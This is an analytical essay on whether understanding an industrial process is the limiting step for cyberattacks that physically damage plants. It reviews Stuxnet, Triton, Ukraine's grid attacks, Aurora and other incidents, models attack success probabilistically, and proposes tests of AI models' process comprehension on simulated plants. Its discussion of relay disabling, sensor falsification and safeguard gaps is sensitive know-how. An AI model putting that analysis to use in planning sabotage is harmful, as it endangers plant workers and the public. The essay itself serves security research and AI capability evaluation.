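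The attackers understood the refinery's safety controllers, but none of this shows that they understood the refinery itself. Schneider had never published the protocol that its engineering software uses to program the controllers, so the attackers had to work it out. They also fitted the malware to the exact model and software version at the site. That was a considerable achievement, but a team could do most of the same work with one of these controllers on a bench, without learning what a refinery does.

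Disabling an SIS also causes no damage by itself, because the refinery keeps running normally until something goes wrong. To cause an explosion or a gas release, the attackers would have had to create a dangerous condition through the ordinary controls and know that the remaining safeguards would not contain it. Midnight Blue's examples of such safeguards include alarms, emergency procedures, protective enclosures and parts that break harmlessly to spare the rest of a machine. Predicting their effects requires knowledge of the particular site. The attackers had access to the ordinary controls, but nobody has published evidence that they knew how to use them to cause harm. Midnight Blue's analysis is not independent support for the importance of such knowledge, since it was joint work with Ali Abbasi, one of the three researchers who coined the term process comprehension.

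The attackers reached the SIS workstation around 23 May, and the first shutdown came about ten days later. That short gap is a slight reason to doubt that they had studied the process in depth. But nobody knows exactly when they first entered the company's network, and they could have stolen drawings and manuals well before they reached the workstation.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

In December 2015, attackers took over the control software of Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. An operator could have done the same from the control desk. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) notes that malware did not directly cause the outage. The attackers also wiped computers to slow the recovery, but the companies quickly switched to manual operation. According to SecurityWeek, the power was out for up to six hours.

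The attackers did not need to know much about electricity to open the breakers in 2015. The operators' screens already showed which breaker was which, and the result of opening one is immediate and obvious. The attack counts as disruption under the definitions used here because it damaged no power equipment, so the attackers did not need to know what would destroy a transformer or how the protection systems would respond.

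A year later attackers returned with Industroyer, also called CrashOverride, malware that could operate breakers by itself. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 it took control of a transmission substation outside Kyiv. Although the malware was much more elaborate than the earlier tools, the outage lasted only a little over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

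Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) first suggested that the attack was more a proof of concept than a full use of the malware. Dragos saw no evidence that the attackers could cause outages longer than a few days, and said the malware's file-wiping component did not physically destroy grid equipment. The security company ESET had described another tool for disabling protective relays, but Dragos could not confirm that it existed.

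A protective relay monitors a power line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, before the fault can damage expensive equipment. Dragos later reassessed the attack and concluded that the attackers had cut the power only to prepare for the last phase, in which they tried to disable these relays. The attempt failed, but its most likely purpose was physical destruction.

Joe Slowik, who wrote the reassessment, explains in ICS Village's conference talk *Mission Kill* why the attackers would want to disable the protection on a line that carries no power. They had seen in 2015 that Ukrainian operators would hurry to restore the supply by hand. If the operators could no longer see the state of the substation on their screens, they might reconnect lines without realising that the relays had stopped protecting them. A disturbance that the relays would normally have cut short could then damage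 the equipment, and repairs might take months.

If this is right, the 2016 attackers understood something that the 2015 attack had not required, and they had learned it from the operators' behaviour. They would also have needed to know what would happen once the lines were live again. Removing the protection does no damage unless there is a fault or surge that the relays would have stopped. No published evidence shows that the attackers had worked out whether reconnecting the lines would cause one, and they may only have hoped it would.

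The evidence for the reassessment is thinner than the number of reports suggests. Slowik's talk, the Dragos paper and SecurityWeek's article all present one analyst's argument, and Idaho National Laboratory, which reaches a similar conclusion, worked from published reports. Slowik also reasons that the attackers "weren't stupid", so they must have wiped the computers for some purpose beyond delaying a recovery that everyone knew would be manual. This is a fair way to guess at their motive but a poor way to establish how well they understood the grid, because it starts by assuming they were competent.

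### How the cases compare

The table lists the published evidence for each part of process comprehension. Where evidence is missing, the attackers may still have had the knowledge.

| Part of process comprehension | Stuxnet | Triton | Ukraine 2015 | Ukraine 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each signal stands for | Strong evidence: the code fits one plant's valves, sensors and drives | No public evidence for the refinery's process signals | The operators' screens supplied it | Enough to operate breakers and to aim at particular relays |
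| How the process responds over time | Strong evidence, especially if the attackers rehearsed with real gas | No public evidence | Hardly necessary, because a breaker acts at once | Some, if the plan depended on what happened at reconnection |
| Which states cause damage | Strong evidence: both versions exploit known weaknesses of the rotor | No public evidence, since investigators found no damaging code | Not necessary for an outage | Indirect evidence, from the choice of relays |
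| Which safeguards stand in the way | Detailed knowledge in the first version | Good knowledge of the safety controllers, but no evidence about the other safeguards | Not necessary for an outage | Knowledge of what relays do, but the attempt to disable them failed |
| What operators will see and do | False readings, and breakages that looked routine | The first shutdown passed for a mechanical fault, apparently by luck | Wiped computers, but a quick manual recovery | Possibly a plan that relied on manual recovery |

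Stuxnet is the only case with good evidence in every row and the only one that probably broke equipment, as the bottleneck thesis predicts. The contrast between the two Ukrainian attacks also fits the thesis, because the attackers apparently had to learn about relays and recovery only when they wanted to cause more than an outage.

Triton was technically impressive, and commentators often mention it alongside Stuxnet, but the public evidence that its attackers understood the plant's process is weaker than for the much simpler 2015 outage in Ukraine. An observer who sees only the malware can easily mistake skill with a plant's controllers for an understanding of its process.

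### What a handful of attacks can prove

Dragos' *Understanding ICS Malware* counts only five families of malware for industrial control systems known before 2020: Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, CrashOverride and Triton. Only three were apparently used to attempt physical damage, and one of those attempts probably succeeded. If plant knowledge made no difference, each attempt had the same chance and exactly one succeeded, it would still be the best-informed one a third of the time. The success of the best-informed attempt is therefore weak evidence that plant knowledge matters, even before allowing for doubts about what Stuxnet destroyed and what the other attackers intended.

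These are also only the attacks that were noticed. The first version of Stuxnet sat in a public malware collection for years before anyone recognised it, and experts examined the first Triton shutdown and found nothing suspicious. A subtle attack that succeeded might still be recorded as a worn bearing or an operator's mistake. Clumsy attacks are easier to find, so the known cases may make attackers look less competent than they are.

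Stuxnet's developers may also have known more about the plant than they needed to damage it. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who did not mind discovery could have skipped much of that work and managed with less knowledge of the plant. The second version also suggests this, since it attacked the same rotors with far less interference in the plant's other systems. Nobody knows which version broke more centrifuges, so nobody can say how much the extra knowledge helped. Stuxnet shows that a state with deep knowledge of a plant can probably damage it, but not how much knowledge is necessary.

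The failures in Saudi Arabia and Ukraine are weaker evidence for the thesis than they look. Software errors stopped the attackers before anyone could find out whether they understood the refinery or the grid well enough. Triton failed at a check between processors, and Slowik says that a mistake in the 2016 malware probably stopped the attack on the relays from being delivered properly.

Triton did fail for lack of process comprehension as Green and colleagues define it, because their definition includes the computational features that keep a plant safe, such as the controller's comparison between its processors. But this makes the thesis less interesting, because a good programmer with the right controller could have found and fixed the fault without any knowledge of refining. If such errors are what usually stop attackers, then the bottleneck is testing, which Assante and Lee's kill chain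 lists as a separate step. Stuxnet fits both explanations equally well, since its developers probably had both the process knowledge and a full-scale test rig. We can't tell from the published cases whether the bottleneck is process comprehension or testing.

Attackers can also cause physical damage with conventional weapons. In September 2019 drones and missiles struck the Abqaiq oil processing plant in Saudi Arabia. Slowik notes that they concentrated on the vessels that make the crude oil fit for export rather than the storage tanks, which suggests that the attackers knew which equipment mattered most. That knowledge was enough to choose a target, and with explosives they did not have to do the harder work of getting past the plant's controls and safeguards. A government that can launch such a strike has less reason to spend years on a cyberattack.

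Experts who have studied these attacks closely disagree about how far the lessons apply elsewhere. Midnight Blue argues that an attack like Triton does not scale easily, because attackers would have to learn each new plant separately. Langner expects imitators to avoid this problem by doing cruder harm at many ordinary plants instead of secretly destroying one well-defended plant. Ordinary plants use similar products from a few vendors, and a control engineer who knows a system at one power station can apply most of that knowledge at another. Langner may be right about disruption, and perhaps about damage at poorly protected sites. Midnight Blue's argument is stronger for a hazardous plant with several independent safeguards, because attackers familiar with similar control equipment would still know little about which pipe will burst or which valve will relieve the pressure.

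The later activity of the group behind Triton does not resolve the question. The US indictment alleges that Gladkikh and others researched similar American refineries in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. FireEye also found the group at another critical infrastructure site. According to CERT-EU (2019), the security team for European Union institutions, the group had been in that site's network for almost a year before it reached the SIS engineering workstation. CERT-EU comments that attackers must learn about a target's industrial process and build tools for it, which often takes years. The group may have spent the year doing this, but it may equally have spent most of it trying to get from the office network to the workstation.

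## Is process comprehension always the limiting step?

An event counts against the bottleneck thesis if it caused physical damage and the attackers had no real understanding of the plant. Six events look like candidates, but only two are known to have caused physical damage, and one of those was a government test.

| Event | Physical result | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora test in Idaho, 2007 | A diesel engine wrecked and its generator damaged | Damage, in a demonstration |
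| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | Heavy damage after staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly | Damage, on the word of one agency |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Production stopped | Disruption; the fire that the hackers claimed is unproven |
| Heating in Lviv, 2024 | Apartment buildings without heat for almost two days | Disruption |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | A valve released extra water for about four hours | Nuisance |
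| US water utilities, 2026 | Changes in water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices | Disruption |

### The German steel mill

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described the steel mill attack in only a few short paragraphs of its annual report for 2014. The attackers used targeted emails to enter the mill's office network and moved from there into the production networks. Control components or whole installations began to fail more and more often. Because of these failures, a blast furnace could not be shut down in a controlled way and ended up in an undefined state, which resulted in "massive" damage to the plant.

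This could easily describe accidental damage. An intruder who crashes enough controllers may leave a furnace in that state without knowing anything about steelmaking. But the BSI also says, without giving evidence, that the attackers had detailed knowledge of the mill's controls and production processes, which would make this an example of attackers using process comprehension.

Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, rated the BSI's account "probably true", although they had no second source, and gave it two out of five for technical detail. They believe the attackers intended the damage, largely because of the BSI's remark about what the attackers knew. They also note that groups using these methods usually steal commercial secrets, and they list people trying out their tools among the possible culprits, "whether the physical damage was intended or not".

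Lee and colleagues worked from an English translation that may have misled them about whom the attackers emailed. They understood the BSI to mean the plant's operators, which would suggest that the attackers were looking for people who knew the process. But the German phrase, *Betreiber von Industrieanlagen*, normally means the companies that run industrial plants.

Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Precursor Analysis Report* gives more detail than the BSI. It identifies the victim as Thyssenkrupp and puts the damage at $4 million, with another $6 million in lost revenue. It suggests that the furnace was Schwelgern 2 in Duisburg, because the company announced in May 2014 that this furnace would close for several weeks of repairs and upgrades, but an ordinary overhaul would have led to the same announcement. The report also states that the attackers needed expertise in steel production, but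 it was based on public information, and the only public basis for that claim is the BSI's assessment.

The damage probably happened, but the BSI has never published enough to show whether it was deliberate. If it was accidental, the mill is the best counterexample to the thesis in the public record, because attackers seriously damaged a well-run industrial site without planning to. If it was deliberate, the attack belongs in the same category as Stuxnet.

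### The Aurora test

A generator connected to the grid has to turn in step with it. If a circuit breaker disconnects the generator and reconnects it after it has drifted out of step, the grid abruptly forces it back into step, which puts great strain on the shaft. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory did this to a 27-ton diesel generator to show the US government that a cyberattack could destroy machinery.

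The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) says the repeated reconnections eventually damaged the generator. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, adds that the engine was beyond repair and was scrapped. At a congressional hearing that October, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), the subcommittee chairman cited a CNN report that the researchers had "successfully destroyed a generator". That may overstate the damage to the generator itself, but nobody seriously disputes that opening and closing a switch broke heavy equipment.

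In *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), published on Langner's website, Perry Pederson calls the attack "fairly trivial" for someone with an engineering background and access to substation equipment. Discovering the weakness, however, took a dedicated team of engineers a lot of work. They had to understand the physics of rotating machines, which are much the same everywhere, so later attackers could reuse most of what the team learned. The knowledge that went into Stuxnet, by contrast, fitted one plant and went out of date when Iran rearranged its cascades.

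Experts disagree about how much an attacker would still have to learn about each site. Joe Weiss, a control system security consultant, argues in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that "any competent power system protection engineer" could cause such an event using public information. Zeller, who worked for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, says that an attacker would need to know the local grid and its connections, and to act when conditions there made the equipment vulnerable.

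They also disagree about the test. Zeller says that it lacked obvious protections, such as a limit on the engine's speed, and that the testers switched off a check that blocks out-of-step reconnection as part of the simulated attack. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which Weiss wrote with three colleagues, says that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled no such equipment. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Zeller's employer sold protective relays, while Weiss and his colleagues were taking part in or supporting trials of devices meant to stop this kind of attack.

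If Zeller is right, a real attacker would have to find the safeguards and get past them to reach the position where the testers started. The normal safeguards would not have helped if Weiss is right. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, told companies that there was "no single answer" (NERC (2010)) and offered them options to develop and test in their own environments. That advice fits a weakness that is general in principle but in practice varies with the local equipment.

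Aurora shows that an attacker can break expensive equipment without understanding the whole plant. It is weaker evidence about how often this would work outside a test. None of the attacks on Ukraine's grid described earlier wrecked a generator this way, although the weakness had been public for years.

### Four events without proven damage

On 27 June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow attacked three Iranian steel companies. *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production* (Debre, 2022), an Associated Press report, said that one of them, Khuzestan Steel, had stopped production. The hackers released a video that they said showed a fire they had caused at the works. The Iran Primer, a timeline from the US Institute of Peace, describes the footage more carefully as "what appeared to be a fire on a production line".

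The company's chief executive, Amin Ebrahimi, denied any damage that would affect customers. WebJosh's *Cyberattack forces Iran steel company to halt production*, apparently a fuller copy of Debre's story, quotes him as calling the attack unsuccessful. It also mentions a local news report that the attack failed because a power cut had already idled the factory. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the attack forced it to stop work, unless some parts of the site were still running.

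The hackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, and the state-owned company had an obvious reason to play it down. Even if the video shows a real fire, it can't show what the attackers knew, whether they had planned the fire, or what it cost to repair the damage. The halt in production is well supported and counts as disruption. The fire may well have been real, but it remains a claim by the attackers.

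In January 2024, attackers disrupted the district heating system in the Ukrainian city of Lviv by sending commands to the heating company's controllers that led to inaccurate measurements. Dragos reported later that year that more than 600 apartment buildings had lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather, but it did not report broken heating equipment.

The Norwegian case was much milder. In April 2025 someone took control of a valve at a small dam in western Norway and opened it fully. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Water flowed out for about four hours before staff noticed. The extra flow, around 500 litres per second, was far less than the river below could carry, and nobody was hurt. The attackers had moved a piece of physical equipment, but opening this valve could not do much harm.

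Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes a series of attacks on American water systems that summer. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin concludes that the disruption so far appears limited. The precautionary notices do not establish that the water was contaminated or that a pump or pipe broke. Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to close for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so the incident does not help us judge what the attackers understood.

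These events show that attackers with modest knowledge can affect the physical world, but the thesis concerns damage.

### When less knowledge is enough

Some equipment has a weakness that many sites share. As with Aurora, engineers have to work out such a weakness only once, and attackers can then use it in many places. A team that would never spend a year and a half studying one chemical plant might find it worthwhile to spend that long on a machine that thousands of plants own.

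Some processes also have thin safety margins. Many plants are safest when stopped, so an emergency shutdown usually protects them from a clumsy attacker. A blast furnace is full of molten iron and cannot simply stop, so losing control of it is dangerous. Lee and colleagues cite the example of an accidental explosion at Port Talbot in Wales in 2001 that killed steelworkers. At such a site, an intruder who only wanted to disrupt production might do lasting damage.

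Safeguards may be missing altogether. The hypothetical water tank from earlier flooded in five minutes when it had no overflow pipe and nobody responded to an alarm. An intruder doesn't need to know the tank's depth or flow rate, because leaving the pump on is enough to flood it. This may explain how hacktivists who misunderstand the processes they interfere with can still cause harm at small utilities.

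An attack requires as much knowledge from an insider as from an outsider, but the insider may already have it. The chairman at the 2007 hearing named insiders, terrorists and nation states as groups that might use the Aurora weakness. A disgruntled engineer would have legitimate access and could know the tags, the alarms and the habits of the night shift, but running a plant does not teach someone how to damage it. Lee and colleagues considered an insider unlikely at the steel mill, because an employee would have had easier ways to cause havoc than sending a deceptive email.

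### Shutting down a plant without understanding it

The limited-knowledge study by Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues tests whether an attacker can choose a good target from the general layout of a control system. The attacker can falsify one sensor's reading and gets a single attempt. They have a diagram of which sensors and set points feed which controllers, and which valves those controllers operate. The diagram doesn't show whether a sensor measures temperature or pressure. They have no model of the chemistry and no simulator to rehearse on. The study doesn't cover how the attacker gained the ability to falsify a reading.

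The researchers used the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant with two different control schemes. They counted a choice as near-optimal if the chosen sensor was among the three that shut the plant down fastest. To identify those sensors, they ran 748 simulations, covering about two and a half years of plant operation, with three kinds of false reading and a range of disturbances.

The first scheme used 16 sensors, and the method selected one. That sensor was among the three fastest for each kind of false reading, which a random guess would have had a 3 in 16 chance of matching. In one setting, falsifying it shut the plant down in about 11 minutes. The second scheme used ten sensors, and the method shortlisted three. Two of the three were near-optimal for two kinds of false reading. Only one was near-optimal for the other kind, so an attacker choosing from the shortlist had a 33 percent chance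 of picking a near-optimal sensor, compared with 30 percent for a random guess. Falsifying any of the three still shut the plant down, while falsifying some of the other sensors never did.

For 15 of the 16 sensors in the first scheme, replacing the reading with an arbitrary constant caused a shutdown, after an average of about 2.7 hours. So an attacker who could falsify a reading but knew nothing about this plant would usually have stopped it. The method mainly made the shutdown faster. That would matter at a real plant, where operators might correct the fault within those hours, but no operators intervened in the simulations.

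The study's 748 simulations show how sensitive the plant was to each sensor, but the method made only two selections, one for each control scheme. Two selections on one chemical process can't establish how often the method would work elsewhere. The attacker also needs a diagram of the particular plant. The researchers point out that such diagrams are sometimes public, and they built a similar one for a university's building controls just by observing network traffic. They could do this because the protocol in those buildings describes its control loops unusually clearly.

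Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues conclude that industrial attacks are easier to prepare than researchers had thought. They are right about forcing the simulated plant to shut down, but the simulation ends when the plant crosses an operating limit, so it cannot show whether any equipment would have broken.

### The bottleneck as a chain of probabilities

The earlier example multiplied the chances of getting in (access), commanding the equipment (control) and knowing enough to cause the damage (comprehension). It left out the final step of carrying out the attack. With that step included, the chance that an attempt causes the intended damage is a product of four probabilities:

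P(damage) = P(access) × P(control, given access) × P(comprehension, given access and control) × P(execution, given all three)

Execution covers everything that can still go wrong, such as a software error or an alert operator.

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. This matters because an attacker already inside can steal drawings and watch the process, and so has a better chance than an outsider of understanding the plant.

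Suppose, with invented values, that the probability of success is 0.5 for access, 0.6 for control, 0.05 for comprehension and 0.4 for execution. The product is 0.006, or six successes in a thousand attempts. Guaranteed access would raise it to 0.012, guaranteed control to 0.01 and guaranteed execution to 0.015. Increasing comprehension to only 0.5 would raise it to 0.06.

That comparison is a little unfair, because comprehension improves tenfold and access only doubles. In a product, doubling one factor has the same effect as doubling any other. A fairer test is to add the same amount to each. Adding 0.1 to access brings the product to 0.0072, to control 0.007 and to execution 0.0075, but adding it to comprehension brings the product to 0.018. Comprehension is the bottleneck in this example because its probability starts so low. If adding 0.1 to comprehension took ten years and adding 0.1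 to access took a week, a sensible attacker would still begin with access.

#### Many attempts

An attacker who does not care which plant is damaged can try many of them. If each attempt has a 0.006 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.994ⁿ. This is 45 percent for 100 attempts and first exceeds 50 percent at 116.

Easier access also matters because it allows more attempts. Suppose entry became so easy that an attacker could make 20 attempts with the resources that one takes now. The chance of at least one success would be about 11 percent, nearly twice the 6 percent chance for a single attempt with the improved comprehension. If the attacker doesn't care which victim is hit, 20 shallow attacks can therefore be more dangerous than one well-informed attack.

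The attempts have to be reasonably independent, though, and repeated attempts at a single plant would not be. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues give their attacker only one attempt because they expect the first anomaly to start an investigation that ends the attacker's access. An attacker who misunderstands pumps will also make the same mistake at every waterworks, so a hundred attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones.

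#### A route that skips comprehension

The calculation so far assumes that an attacker who doesn't understand the plant always fails. Suppose instead that such an attacker goes ahead anyway and breaks something with probability *b*. The probability of gaining both access and control is 0.3. After that, the attacker either understands the plant and succeeds (0.05 × 0.4) or doesn't understand it but still breaks something (0.95 × *b*). The total probability is 0.3 × (0.02 + 0.95*b*).

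| | Attacks without comprehension never work (*b* = 0) | They work one time in five (*b* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Access guaranteed | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Comprehension raised to 0.5 | 6.0% | 9.0% |

With *b* at 0.2, guaranteed access helps more than the tenfold rise in comprehension. For these starting values, the two improvements help equally when *b* is about 0.11, and access matters more if an attacker with no understanding has a better chance than that of breaking something.

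The model makes the dispute about thin margins and missing safeguards more precise. *b* is presumably very low at a chemical plant with an SIS and relief valves, but it could be high at an unattended pumping station with no alarms. People who disagree about whether comprehension is the bottleneck may have different plants in mind. If the damage at the steel mill was accidental, *b* was higher at a large industrial site than most engineers would have guessed, which is why that case matters so much.

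A single set of averages for all attackers can also be misleading. A state team may be good at all four steps, while a hacktivist group may be poor at most of them. Multiplying the averages understates the danger because the skills an attack needs tend to occur together in the same team.

### Costly steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a bottleneck by the time, money or skill that a stage of an attack requires, rather than by probability. It starts from the idea that some stages have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, which keeps most people from attempting an attack. On this view, the main danger from a new technology is that it makes such a stage quick, cheap or possible without rare skills.

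Ten offensive security experts at Google considered what it would take for a Google security specialist of average skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. They estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each of the seven stages in Lockheed Martin's model of an office intrusion. Any stage that accounted for at least 10 percent of the total counted as a bottleneck.

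By this definition an attack can have several bottlenecks. Weaponisation (building the malware or other tools) was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19 percent. Actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came to do) was a bottleneck in five cases and took about 18 percent, though the SolarWinds espionage campaign alone accounted for much of that.

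These figures can't confirm or refute the thesis about process comprehension. None of Lockheed Martin's stages is specifically for learning how a plant works, so that effort would be spread over reconnaissance, weaponisation and actions on objectives. Only two of the 13 cases involved industrial equipment, and no more than two experts estimated each case, all of them specialists in computer security. The framework also gives Stuxnet as an example of an attack through unknown software flaws, and the bottlenecks it lists for that type mostly concern finding and exploiting such flaws. The list leaves out the knowledge of centrifuges that, on Langner's account, the attackers had before they used any of those flaws.

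The most expensive stage may also not be the one most likely to fail. A government may spend most of its budget on a stage that it is almost certain to complete, while a cheap stage, such as relying on an operator not to look at a gauge, has a high chance of failing. Making the expensive stage cheaper would not improve that government's chances much, but it would let poorer attackers try, which would increase the number of attempts.

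### Access, testing and motive

Access is the most obvious alternative to comprehension as the limiting step, and it matters far more at a well-guarded refinery than at an exposed waterworks. Commanding the equipment can be a separate obstacle, because it can require knowledge of the device rather than of the process. A security specialist told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it successfully.

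Testing may be harder to replace than either. The Aurora engineers understood the physics well enough to expect the generator to break, and Pederson writes that they "knew we were out to destroy a generator". But they still needed a real machine, a national laboratory and government approval to prove it, and the laboratory's risk assessment listed many problems that could have derailed the test. Few attackers can buy a generator to destroy in a test. The rest must run their first real test on the victim's equipment, where a mistake may expose them, as it exposed the attackers behind Triton.

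In the probability model, testing raises the chance of execution, but it also improves comprehension by correcting wrong ideas about how the process behaves. If knowledge became easy to get while test equipment stayed expensive, execution might soon become the bottleneck. When comprehension is at 0.5, execution has the lowest probability in the example, at 0.4.

Motive determines how many attacks are attempted but has little effect on whether they succeed. If only one in twenty capable groups wants to break equipment, there will be one-twentieth as many attempts as if they all did, and damaging attacks will be rare even if most attempts would work. Aurora may be an example. If Weiss is right that the knowledge is public and any competent specialist could use it, the world's generators must have been protected by limited access, lack of motive or safeguards that work better than Weiss thinks,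 rather than by a lack of comprehension.

Motive can also limit damage when attackers could do more but choose not to. Predatory Sparrow said it carried out the steelworks attacks with "extreme care" to prevent harm to people, according to IranWire's *Hacking group Predatory Sparrow takes down steel plants in Iran*. The claim makes the group look good, and if the local report about the power cut is correct, the workers may have been safe because the factory was idle. But such care would itself require process comprehension, since an attacker who wants to stop a steelworks without injuring anyone has to know where the molten metal is and when people are near it.

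## How can a test separate process comprehension from hacking skill?

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a cyber range focused on operational technology. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks safely. The model failed to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the IT sections. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

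When a task has several steps, a single end-to-end score doesn't show which step caused a failure. A success doesn't show how much the model understood either, because it may have found a route that needed little understanding. Counting completed steps helps a little. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview completed 22 of 32 steps on average. But a model that stops at step 10 never attempts step 25, so the count doesn't measure how well it would have done there.

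To measure process comprehension, testers have to start the model at the point where it needs comprehension rather than hacking skill. They can build such a test by combining parts that researchers have already tried separately.

### Handing over the access

The testers give the model working access to the control system of a simulated plant. The model can read values and change set points and outputs using simple tools that require no knowledge of industrial protocols. It doesn't have to steal passwords or find software flaws, so a skilled hacker starts with the same access as an unskilled one.

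*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes something close to this, built for a peaceful purpose. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and a simulated SIS with 11 interlocks, which are automatic actions that override the ordinary controls when a measurement crosses a limit. AI agents try to keep the plant running after something breaks. They all have the same operator-level actions, such as changing a set point or starting a spare pump, and none can switch off an interlock.

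A test of damage would need to allow a wider set of actions, but it too should probably not give the model access to the interlocks. Getting into a separate safety system is mostly a hacking problem, as Triton showed, and a model given that access would have much less need to understand the safeguards.

The testers must also decide whether the simulated plant keeps running while the model makes a decision. Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock during each decision. This is the right choice for measuring what a model understands, but it overstates how well a slow model would perform on a real reactor, which would keep running.

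### Five levels of information

Testers can hold access constant and vary what they tell the model. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this for ordinary hacking. In its tests on web applications, an agent first received only the application's address. At the next level, the testers also told it which pages had weaknesses, and then what type of weakness each page had. More concrete hints raised the best system's success rate from 16.1 to 33.0 percent, so part of its difficulty was finding the weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

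A plant needs different hints. Each level here includes everything from the levels above it.

| Level | What the testers add | What a jump in the score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled signals | Live and past readings under meaningless names | This is the starting point |
| Labelled signals | Tags, units and operator screens | The model could not tell what the signals stood for |
| Control logic | The controllers' programs, with engineers' comments | It had misjudged how the controls would react |
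| Full drawings | The P&ID, equipment sizes, and lists of alarms and shutdowns | It had missed equipment or safeguards that the controllers do not operate |
| Expert's briefing | An engineer's account of how this plant behaves and how its staff work | It lacked tacit knowledge, or could not combine the documents |

The size of each jump depends on the order in which testers provide the materials. Control logic may seem to add nothing if the drawings come first, because the drawings already provide most of the same information. To measure how much the drawings help on their own, testers need some runs without the control logic.

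The briefing is the hardest level to write because it should explain the plant but leave the plan for breaking it to the model. If the engineer supplies the plan, the test only measures how well the model follows instructions.

The model may also ignore what the engineer wrote. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) asked seven recent models to diagnose faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, first alone and then with a specialist statistical program's diagnosis. In 295 cases the program was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and in 140 of those the model's final answer was still wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the program's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, but it also gave up most of its own correct answers when the program was wrong.

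If a briefing about the plant barely changes the model's score, the model may have already known the information, or it may have read the briefing but not used it. A few factual questions about the briefing would help distinguish these cases. The testers should also give some runs an equally long briefing about a different plant, to check that any improvement comes from the content.

### Scoring the five parts

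The same simulated plant can supply a separate exam on each part of process comprehension.

To test whether a model can identify what each signal stands for, the evaluator gives it unlabelled readings and a list of equipment to match them to. The evaluator then scores the matches against the simulator's definitions and compares the result with random matching.

For **how the process responds over time**, the testers describe a change and ask what a certain reading will be some minutes later. They then make the change and compare the prediction with the actual reading. The interval matters because a model can score well at ten seconds by predicting no change, and at a day by assuming that the controllers will have returned the reading to its setpoint. The informative questions are about times in between. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, for example, the control loops take 8 to 33 minutes to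 settle after small changes. The testers should report how much the model improves on both of these default predictions.

Testing whether a model knows **which states cause damage** requires questions about combinations of readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gave five models 60 scenarios. The models were nearly perfect when one sensor exceeded its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several sensors were high and each was below its limit. They were old or small by the standards of late 2026, so these results don't show what current models can do. But they would have scored close to full marks on an exam made only of single-limit questions, which require only comparing a reading with its limit.

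For **which safeguards stand in the way**, the model lists the safeguards that would act after a given change, in order. It should lose marks for inventing safeguards as well as for missing them. Some questions should include a safeguard that cannot work. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, an interlock can command a vent valve to open fully while a fault keeps the valve from opening fully. A model that has only read the logic would predict that the pressure will fall.

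**What operators will see and do** is the hardest part to score, because most simulators contain no operators. Khan, Volpatto and colleagues argue in *Cyber Range for Industrial Control Systems (CR-ICS) for Simulating Attack Scenarios* that an industrial plant is partly a social system, and that equations for the machinery need to be combined with models of human behaviour. The testers could write a simple rule, such as an operator who stops the pump two minutes after an alarm, but then the model would be predicting the rule rather than what real operators would do. It would be better to record real control-room staff on the same simulator and score the model against the range of their actions. This would still be imperfect, because people in an exercise expect trouble.

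A model can score well on each of the five parts and still fail at a full attack. If the parts are independent, a model with an 80 percent chance of getting each one right gets all five right only 33 percent of the time. A model that scores poorly but still damages the plant is a bigger problem for the bottleneck thesis, because it apparently did not need the knowledge it lacked.

### A worked example

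Suppose a model damages the simulated plant in 5 percent of runs when it has to break in by itself, 20 percent when the testers give it access, and 70 percent when they also give it an expert's briefing. In the first two conditions, the model sees only labelled signals once it is inside.

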